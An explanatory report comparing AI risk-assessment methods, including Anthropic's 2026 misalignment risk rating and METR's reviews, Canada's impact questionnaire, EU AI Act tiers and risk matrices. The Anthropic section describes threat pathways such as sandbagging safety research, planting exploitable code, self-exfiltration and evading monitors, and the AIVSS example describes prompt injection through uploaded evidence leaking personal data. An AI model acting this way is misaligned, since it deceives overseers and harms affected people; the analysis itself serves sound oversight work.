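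In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found that they could give implausible results. The methods' inventors had usually supported them with a single worked example. Steve Barrett and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), after trying to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI model couldn't help with serious cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to produce, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. On this evidence, a confidence figure is useful for finding an argument's weakest claim, but developers shouldn't use it to decide whether to launch a model.

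### Anthropic's "low" rating in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one of the most detailed judgements of this kind published by an AI company. It covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August and raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

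The danger is that a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later harm more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic describes eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research (sandbagging), hidden weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It then considers three kinds of misalignment.

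| Kind of misalignment | How dangerous Anthropic judges it | Whether Anthropic would limit a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known from observed behaviour | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The middle row depends heavily on what "very unlikely" means. In the IPCC's sense, it would allow up to a 10% chance that such misalignment exists. If "somewhat likely" meant 60%, and every such model attempted a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe that Anthropic failed to limit could be 4%, which few people would call low. Anthropic presumably means much less than 10%, but readers have to guess how much less.

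Four arguments support the judgement that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the nature of the training, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic considers that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments that each cut the odds to a fifth would together cut them to 1/625 of their starting value, but these four aren't independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models couldn't hide their misbehaviour, and the alignment tests have much the same weakness.

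For this reason, the most important claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the checks Anthropic uses to observe them. If that claim is wrong, much of the other evidence loses its value. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly in larger models.

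The argument about limiting harm relies on a similar chain of steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them in places that Anthropic monitors, and the monitoring would probably catch at least one, after which staff could respond. An event tree would show the same steps. The chain applies poorly to sandbagging, since deliberately poor work may look like an honest mistake.

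### METR's test of the rating

An evaluator can check the information and reasoning behind a rating of "low", and can see whether someone else reaches the same conclusion, but cannot check the rating against a count of catastrophes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, assessing whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous, and where METR itself disagreed with the result.

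In October, three METR researchers examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the rating was right, but largely for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In Clymer's terms, they accepted the argument from inability and had doubts about the arguments from control and trustworthiness.

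The difference affects whether the rating is likely to hold for the next model. If good training and monitoring keep the risk low, a more capable model produced in the same way might deserve the same rating. But if the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the rating becomes less reliable as those capabilities improve. A reader who saw only that both organisations had said "low" would not know about this difference.

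They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious, because if Anthropic would have concluded "low" whether the true risk was low or high, its conclusion is very weak evidence that the risk is low. The conclusion may still be right, but it would need other evidence to support it.

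Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report. It included examples, withheld from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have judged that part of the argument properly without those examples. The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report, so they were mostly testing Anthropic's reasoning while relying on its account of the facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

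METR has had more information about another risk, that of AI speeding up AI research. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this "very low", relying primarily on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the conclusion inadequately supported. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace, its early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

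With this fuller access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR could dispute whether they had crossed it because Anthropic had defined the threshold as a number and recorded an estimate to compare with it. An evaluator has no such calculation to repeat when a risk is only rated "low".

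## Using questionnaires and tiers with predefined results

When results are predefined, assessors answer set questions, a rule turns the answers into one of a few possible results, and each result comes with duties set in advance. This method leaves assessors less room for choice than a written judgement, where they choose a rating such as "low" and decide what it means. The capability tiers in the EU Code of Practice use roughly this method for advanced models. Governments also use it for ordinary systems like the agency's, usually in the form of a questionnaire. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 frameworks and found that all 13 with a step-by-step procedure relied on a questionnaire or checklist.

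### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (consultations and safeguards). The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score.

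| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80% of them, its raw score is reduced by 15%; otherwise, the raw score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

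The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level. The table lists the main ones as they stood before the June 2025 amendment.

| | Level I: little or no impact (0–25%) | Level II: moderate (26–50%) | Level III: high (51–75%) | Level IV: very high (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
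| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

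A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the second result. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### The benefit letters as a Canadian case

If the agency were Canadian, it would first have to work out whether the rules apply. They cover systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A model that calculates a claimant's payment is clearly covered. If a caseworker has already made the decision and the model only writes the letter, the agency could argue that the rules don't apply, even though the letter tells the claimant when her evidence is due.

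Suppose the agency accepts that they do. It can answer some of the questions easily, using the wording in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Subject of the question | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Type of decision | Social assistance |
| Process difficult to interpret or explain | Yes |
| Full or partial automation | Partial, because a caseworker approves each letter |
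| Share of clients the system applies to | 100% |
| Personal information as input | Yes |
| A way to challenge the decision | Yes |

Other answers need judgement. The agency has to say whether the impacts are "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" or "irreversible". The questionnaire allows only one answer for the whole system, even though a lost £150 is likely reversible and a missed appeal is difficult to reverse.

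The written guidance lists the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer, so the agency has to get its total from the online tool. Suppose the raw score is 45, which is 26.6% of the maximum and falls in Level II. The agency has 61 of the 77 possible mitigation points, which is less than the 80% (61.6 points) required for a deduction, so it gets none.

The agency had answered no to the mitigation question on whether it will train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If it changes that answer to yes, and the answer is worth one point, it has 62 mitigation points. The 15% deduction then applies, the score falls to 38.25, or 22.6%, and the system moves to Level I. According to the table, the agency then no longer needs an outside review or a notice to claimants.

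Training may well be useful, but it is hard to see why one course should replace both an outside review and a notice. At the design stage, the agency only has to promise the course. Before launch, it has to say whether the training has taken place, but this answer is also self-reported.

Mitigation usually does not change the level. Under the published scoring rules, the deduction lowers the level only for raw scores of about 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149. A department with a raw score of 60 would stay in Level II even if it had every safeguard on the list.

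### The EU AI Act's categories

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, describe four categories: unacceptable risk, such as social scoring; high risk, such as safety components in critical infrastructure; limited risk, such as chatbots; and low risk. They turned the legal rules into a series of questions. The first questions establish whether the Act applies and whether the system's purpose is banned. The next cover whether the system belongs to a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or has a use the Act lists as high-risk. The last determine whether users must be told they are dealing with AI. A system can be both high-risk and limited-risk, in which case both sets of duties apply.

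The assessor doesn't have to estimate how often the system goes wrong. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. If an agency in the EU used a model to work out entitlements, the model would normally be high-risk regardless of its error rate. If the model only worded decisions that caseworkers had already made, the agency could argue that it was outside the list, or that it fell under the exception for narrow procedural tasks. That exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

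This replaces a question about probability with one about legal meaning, which can be just as hard to answer. In 2023 the German appliedAI Institute used a draft of the Act to classify 106 business AI systems. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%.

Schnitzer and colleagues had 78 employees of one large company try their questions on AI systems. They observed 11 and let the other 67 work alone. Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about other product laws, which requires some knowledge of 20 pieces of legislation. In the observed sessions, several people answered the questions on banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the rule concerned its intended use, and this often led to the wrong category. They designed the study to find out what people struggled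 with, so it doesn't provide an error rate for the categories as a whole.

### HUDERIA's graded judgements about rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted the HUDERIA method in 2024 to support its treaty on AI. The method has four parts: an analysis of the system's context; consultation with the people it may affect; an assessment of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; and a plan for reducing those risks.

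In the third part, assessors judge each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects), its reversibility and its probability. The agency might judge that a letter wrongly denying a right of appeal has a serious scale, a small scope, effects that are hard to reverse and a low probability before it introduces fixed wording. It would judge the scattered £150 losses separately, whereas Canada's questionnaire would combine both harms into one score.

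The method sets the questions and the order of work, but it has no calculator that turns the four judgements into a level with fixed duties, so it is only a partial example of a predefined output. Assessors can respond to details that no questionnaire would anticipate, but two teams may reach different conclusions about the same letter, and a regulator would have to read their reasons to find out why.

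### AIVSS and the scoring of security flaws

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has developed a score for vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that can take actions for themselves. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS, the standard 10-point scale for the severity of software flaws. Version 0.5, a draft from 2025, uses this formula:

```
AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + agentic risk score) / 2 × threat multiplier
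```

The agentic risk score is the sum of ten factors, including how independently the system acts, what tools it can use and how unpredictable it is. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and somewhat lower if they aren't.

Suppose attackers are making the agency's model reveal other people's details by hiding instructions in the evidence that claimants upload. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9, which is critical. The model only drafts text, so it scores 3 for its agentic features. The AIVSS score is (9 + 3) / 2 × 1 = 6, which would be "medium" on the CVSS scale. The flaw is just as damaging, but averaging makes it look less urgent. This happens whenever the agentic score is lower than the CVSS score, so a team should keep the CVSS score beside the AIVSS score.

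CVSS scores are given to a decimal place, but their inputs are partly subjective. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate vulnerabilities they had already rated about nine months earlier, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating.

| Method | What the assessor mainly supplies | How the result follows |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Facts about the project and ratings of its impacts | Points add up to one of four levels |
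| EU AI Act | The system's purpose and legal setting | Legal rules assign one or more categories |
| HUDERIA | Reasoned judgements about each possible harm | Assessors weigh four factors |
| AIVSS | Ratings of a flaw and of the system around it | A formula gives a score out of 10 |

### What speaks for a predefined result

A questionnaire can be quick to fill in. The Government of Canada's page for an older version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* told users to allow at least 35 minutes. Gathering the information takes much longer, since the department needs to know about its data, clients and supplier, and about the law. An agency with hundreds of small systems can't commission a detailed study of each one, but a short questionnaire can show which ones need more attention.

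Two departments that give the same answers to the same version of the questionnaire get the same level, however persuasive their managers are. Departments also know in advance which duties each level carries. If the agency expects to reach Level III, it can design its system from the start so that a human makes each final decision.

These methods reduce the need for expertise but don't eliminate it. A predefined rule combines the answers, so assessors don't have to decide how much a privacy risk matters compared with a financial one. They still need knowledge to answer the questions. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that applying the EU categories requires a mix of legal, technical and subject expertise, and the Canadian guidance recommends a team drawn from several fields.

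### Boundaries and weights

The training course in the Canadian example shows that a trivial difference at a boundary can change the duties. Yet raw scores of 44 and 84 both fall in Level II and bring the same duties, although one is almost twice the other. The published bands also leave small gaps. A score of 43 is 25.4%, which lies between "0% to 25%" and "26% to 50%", so the level depends on how the software rounds.

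Boundaries between levels are unavoidable, but they would matter less if the points used to assign the levels had a firm basis. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging how important it was relative to the others. That is a reasonable way to produce a first version, but the public guidance doesn't report any test of the points against harm that systems later caused, or explain why the mitigation rule uses 80% and 15%.

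With these weights, good answers about a project and its data can offset a very serious effect on people. The 20 questions on impact and the one on the type of decision are worth 60 points in total. A system with the worst possible score on all of them and zero everywhere else would reach 35.5%, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". With the worst possible score on the data questions as well, it would reach 68%, which is Level III. Neither case reaches Level IV, although the directive describes Level IV decisions as those that often have irreversible and perpetual effects. These are extreme cases, since no real system would score zero on all the other questions.

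### Risks the questions miss

The Canadian questionnaire has no scored question about how often the system makes mistakes. The agency could therefore give the same answers, and get the same level, for a version of its model that harms 200 claimants a year and one that harms 2,000. As with the British toolkit's prompt questions, the agency could also answer every question truthfully and still overlook the missing date check.

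A more serious flaw is that the guidance tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can hide a risk. A department that hasn't investigated whether lost appeals can be reopened would select "reversible", which would lower its score. A few questions avoid this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer.

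Xia and colleagues also found that only two of the 16 frameworks they reviewed considered the risks that remain after safeguards are in place or that the safeguards create. At the agency, for example, a second check of every letter would delay the letters further.

### Answers chosen to reach a tier

In Canada, the senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for completing its assessment. That official usually wants the project to go ahead and can see which answers would add work. Many questions, such as whether an economic impact is "moderate" or "high", allow a favourable answer without lying. Public Services and Procurement Canada rated one of its own systems "very effective" at meeting client needs, and the assessment shows that this answer added no points.

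This is an opportunity for gaming, and there appears to be no published evidence of how often Canadian departments take it. Evidence from French labour regulation gives some reason for concern. Many of the rules apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and in 2016 Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen reported an unusually large number of firms just below that size. An auditor could check AI assessments for the same pattern, with scores clustering just under 25% or mitigation scores clustering at exactly 62.

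Organisations can also avoid a tier by deciding that the rules don't apply to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but each employer decides whether the requirement covers its tool. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may not use such a tool.

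### Evidence from completed assessments

There are few completed Canadian assessments to study. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published by August of that year, more than five years after the directive was introduced. An official told the organisation, for *AI Governance on the Ground*, that the assessments varied in quality and were better when departments worked with the central team, which is optional. No public audit appears to have had a second team answer the same questions and compare the resulting levels, although this would be the most direct test of whether similar systems receive similar levels.

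Two published results for systems that help process employment insurance claims show how difficult comparison can be. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system give a raw score of 30 and Level I, with no outside review or notice. The results for the other, which ranks claims for recalculation, give a raw score of 27 and Level II. If the percentage bands were the same, a score of 27 could reach Level II only with a maximum below 108 points, and a score of 30 could stay in Level I only with a maximum above about 115. The departments most likely used different versions of the questionnaire, since an earlier version had 51 risk questions instead of 65. Anyone who compares raw scores therefore needs to know the version and its maximum.

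*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. The published scores provide little information about either.

### Overrides, written reasons and outside review

An override lets people depart from the calculated result if they explain why in writing. Overrides work best if raising a level is easier than lowering one. At the agency, any member of the team could raise the level, but lowering it would need approval from someone outside the project. The agency could also set a minimum, so that a "very high impact" on anyone's rights means at least Level III, whatever the total. Overrides can lead to similar systems being treated differently, so someone should record and count them. If teams keep raising the level of the same kind of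 system, the weights probably need to change.

When an answer is uncertain, the agency could run the questionnaire twice, once with the favourable answer and once with the unfavourable one. If the levels differ, it should use the higher one until it finds out which answer is right.

Free-text answers make a questionnaire easier to check because they can show the reasoning behind a choice, which a ticked box does not. Participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study liked being able to explain their choices, especially when they were unsure, although the text had no effect on the category. Canada's questionnaire now asks departments to describe why they chose each impact rating. If the agency writes "moderate, because caseworkers check every draft", a reviewer can ask what the caseworkers compare the draft with.

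Someone still has to read those explanations. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review for Levels II, III and IV, but not Level I. A department that scores its system too low, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore avoid the review most likely to catch the error. A central team could close much of this gap by checking a random sample of Level I assessments and every assessment within a few points of a boundary. Reviewers should answer the most important questions themselves before seeing the department's answers, and should watch how people use the system. At the agency, they would sit beside a caseworker while she approves twenty letters.

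## Scoring likelihood and impact on a grid

A questionnaire like Canada's gives a whole system one level, so it doesn't show the agency which of its forty hazards to deal with first. To rank hazards, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact that a team can fill in during a single meeting. But *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 faults in the method, and some come from the arithmetic, so even careful assessors run into them.

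### How the British toolkit scores a risk

The impact table in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* covers money, downtime, staff turnover, complaints and effects that are harder to measure, such as a "slight decrease" in public trust. Two of its money scales appear here beside the likelihood bands.

| Level | Likelihood | Impact | Financial loss | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare (under 5%) | Negligible | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 |
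| 2 | Unlikely (5–20%) | Minor | £10,000–£50,000 | £1,000–£5,000 |
| 3 | Possible (20–50%) | Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 | £5,000–£20,000 |
| 4 | Likely (50–80%) | Major | £200,000–£1 million | £20,000–£100,000 |
| 5 | Almost certain (over 80%) | Catastrophic | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 |

Assessors can base the likelihood level on past records, tests of the model, expert judgement or a trial release. They then multiply it by the impact level. They may also weight the scores. For a system that only staff use, for example, they might give less weight to financial risks and more to problems with redress.

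Choosing an impact level can be difficult. The agency gave its wrong letters an impact of 2 because £30,000 a year is a minor financial loss. But claimants lose the money, and the toolkit doesn't specify whether its "cost to citizens" is the cost to each person or to everyone together. The impact is 1 if it is the £150 each claimant loses, and 4 if it is the £30,000 they lose together. With a likelihood of 5, the same letters could score 5, 10 or 20.

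If a risk has several possible outcomes, the toolkit lets assessors use either the highest impact score or an average weighted by how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a faulty update costs £30,000 nine times in ten, when someone notices it quickly, and £3 million otherwise. The highest impact score is 5, while the weighted average is 2.3, which is close to "minor". The average loss in pounds is £327,000, which is "major". Averaging the scores understates the loss because the losses in pounds rise much faster than the scores.

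### Where the scores mislead

This is the full set of scores.

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 5** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as an almost certain but negligible loss (5 × 1). A 4% chance of losing £10 million and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 both score 5, but their expected losses are £400,000 and £4,500. The outer bands make this worse because they are so wide. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance are both "rare", and losses of £1.1 million and £1 billion are both "catastrophic". The agency's scattered errors score 10 and its faulty update scores 5, although their expected losses are equal.

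The scores can also put risks in the wrong order. In this example, an organisation sets impact level 3 at £1 million and level 5 at £100 million.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of losing £1 million | 4 | 3 | 12 | £0.7 million |
| 10% chance of losing £100 million | 2 | 5 | 10 | £10 million |

A 70% chance of losing £100,000 scores 12, and a 10% chance of losing £10 million scores 10, even though the second risk has an expected loss 14 times as large. The toolkit's own thresholds are lower but can produce the same reversal.

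This happens because the levels are only ranks. A loss of £100 million is 100 times a loss of £1 million, but its level, 5, is less than twice the other's, 3. If each level represented a value ten times the one before, the level numbers would work like logarithms, and assessors should add them instead of multiplying. On two such scales, the pairs 1 and 5, 3 and 3, and 5 and 1 would represent risks of about the same size. Adding gives 6 each time, but multiplying gives 5, 9 and 5, which ranks the middle pair too high. Adding wouldn't be enough to fix the toolkit's scores, though, because its likelihood bands don't rise by a constant factor. With adding, the two risks in the table would tie at 7.

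The choice of event can affect the score more than the arithmetic does. The agency's wrong letters score 2 if the event is harm from a single letter and 10 if it is any harm during the year. The toolkit's likelihood scale doesn't specify which event to use.

Both scores can also stay the same after an improvement. If a second check cuts the number of harmful letters from 200 to 50 out of 200,000, the chance per letter is 0.025%, which is still "rare", and harm within the year is still "almost certain". The financial loss falls to £7,500, which is negligible, but the team might keep the impact at 2 because the errors still slightly reduce public trust. Neither score would then change, although the check prevented three-quarters of the harm.

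### What a grid can put in order

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out how far any matrix can agree with a calculation. He assumed that the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its impact. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof with both scales running from 0 to 1 and with coloured cells, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox set three conditions for a sensible colouring:

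- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** If likelihood and impact rise gradually, a risk can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox applied it only to red and green.

These conditions rule out almost every colouring. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve. For instance, a probability of 0.2 with an impact of 0.8 gives 0.16, and so does 0.4 with 0.4. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so if a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks are then larger than some red ones, which breaks weak consistency.

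The bottom row can't contain a red cell either, because its probabilities go down to zero, so every cell in it includes tiny risks. The same applies to the lowest-impact column. For a grid with three colours and four levels on each scale, only one pattern meets all three conditions.

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 4** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
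| **Likelihood 3** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **Likelihood 2** | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Likelihood 1** | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In this pattern, the worst impact at the lowest likelihood is green. Many organisations would object, with good reason if their top impact level has no ceiling, as in the toolkit. A cell that contains both a 4% chance of losing £1 billion and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing £1.1 million can't sensibly be either red or green, so the agency has to estimate the risks in it individually.

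Even a correctly coloured grid often can't show which of two risks is larger. A red risk is always larger than a green one, but a yellow risk may be larger than a red one or smaller than a green one, and either of two risks with the same colour may be larger. If risks are spread evenly across a three-by-three grid, a randomly chosen pair has one red and one green risk only 12% of the time. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of pairs, for example less than 10%. A reader who looks at the cells as well as the colours can compare somewhat more pairs, since a risk in a higher band on both scales is certainly larger.

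Many matrices in use don't meet Cox's conditions. A review of oil-industry papers, described in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

Cox also objected to using the categories to allocate a safety budget. Cutting the yearly chance of a £3 million loss from 4% to 1% saves the agency an expected £90,000 a year but leaves the toolkit's score at 5. Cutting the yearly chance of a £5,000 loss from 85% to 75% saves an expected £500 a year and lowers the score from 5 to 4. A manager who wanted to show lower scores would choose the second option.

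### When the ranking is worse than chance

A matrix does worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. For example, suppose the probability and impact of each risk add up to 0.75, on scales from 0 to 1. A simple matrix divides each scale at 0.5 and rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5, and "medium" if only one is.

| Probability | Impact | Rating | Probability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
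| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

In this case every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so a manager would do better to pick at random than to follow the matrix. Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless". The pattern is plausible because organisations usually deal first with dangers that are both frequent and severe, which tends to leave those that are rare and severe or common and mild.

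Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on data about twelve infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as the argument requires. Yet the matrix did not place any real infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk, though it grouped together "low" risks that differed a thousandfold. It produced such reversals only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend.

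The result is mildly reassuring, but it depends on severity scores that the researchers assigned, such as 100,000 for HIV and 10 for a mild virus. The comparison therefore tested whether the matrix agreed with a formula, which could itself be wrong about the harm. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend keeping matrices, but using them to inform decisions rather than drive them.

### How people read a matrix

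Even if the assessors place every risk correctly, a board may misread the grid. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. Participants compared invented flood risks and answered questions such as which of two measures would reduce a risk more. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18, while people who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

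The second experiment varied the numbers on the axes. One group saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The first group averaged 7.6 correct answers, and the second averaged 10.4. The second group still did better when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the axis.

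The toolkit's impact labels run from 1 to 5, although most of its money thresholds are four or five times the previous one. Labels proportional to the harm would probably help a board read the grid. They would also make it valid to multiply impact scores by likelihood scores, provided the likelihood labels were proportional to the probabilities.

The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, also reports that people favour measures that move a risk from one colour to another, even when a different choice would be better. Highly numerate people showed this bias most, and they are also the most likely to use matrices. The centre recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform. However, these studies tested how people read a finished matrix, not how well assessors fill one in.

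### The case for using one anyway

The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts many of these criticisms but still recommends matrices for workshops. In his experience, they prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating, keep meetings on track and direct decision-makers to the highest priorities. He also warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He has since argued that critics study matrices in isolation from the inputs, which he compares to using a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose to learn how people use the drug.

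He is probably right about the discussion. If the engineer scores the likelihood of wrong dates as 2 and the caseworker scores it as 5, they will soon find out that nobody checks the date. But they would learn the same from writing down percentages, and they could ignore the score afterwards. The defence also doesn't resolve Cox's main point, because good inputs can still produce a bad ranking, as in the earlier example, where the 70% and 10% chances could both be exactly right.

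A stronger argument for matrices is that they take little time. If each hazard took ten minutes, the agency could score forty in less than seven hours, while a numerical model of each one might take weeks. The agency should use the grid to set aside small risks, not to rank large ones. Under the toolkit's financial thresholds, a risk at level 1 or 2 on both scales has an expected loss of at most £10,000 (20% of £50,000), so the agency could reasonably leave it for later. It should look closely at anything with an impact of 5, however unlikely, since a rule such as "analyse everything that scores 10 or more" would exclude the faulty update.

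The agency also has to check that the small risks don't add up to a large one. Thirty of them could have a combined expected loss of £300,000, and the agency couldn't tell this from the scores. An international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues lists two limitations of matrices, among others: risks can't be combined, and ratings vary between raters.

### Bands that span orders of magnitude

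Wisakanto and colleagues kept the grid but changed its scales and how assessors estimate likelihood and combine results. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents at nuclear plants. After the hazard search, assessors give each scenario one of six severity levels.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Reference example |
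|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad crash involving several cars |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
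| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

Each threshold for deaths is about 20 to 140 times the one before, and the steps grow because AI harms can spread from one part of society to another. Other columns cover job losses, environmental damage and social disruption. The agency can't use this scale, since even its £3 million faulty update falls below level 1, but it could apply the same principle to smaller sums.

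The likelihood levels run from 0 to 8. Level 8 covers odds between 1 in 10 and certainty, level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each of the next six levels down is ten times less likely than the one above it. Examples such as a hole-in-one in golf help assessors picture the odds. A fixed table converts each pair of likelihood and impact levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

These scales separate risks that tie in the British toolkit. An almost certain harm at severity level 1 gets a risk level of 4, while a globally catastrophic harm gets a 6 even at odds of 1 in 50 million. The scales also correct the kind of reversal shown earlier. A 70% chance of $100 million in damage gets a 4 and a 5% chance of $10 billion gets a 6, the same order as their expected losses of $70 million and $500 million.

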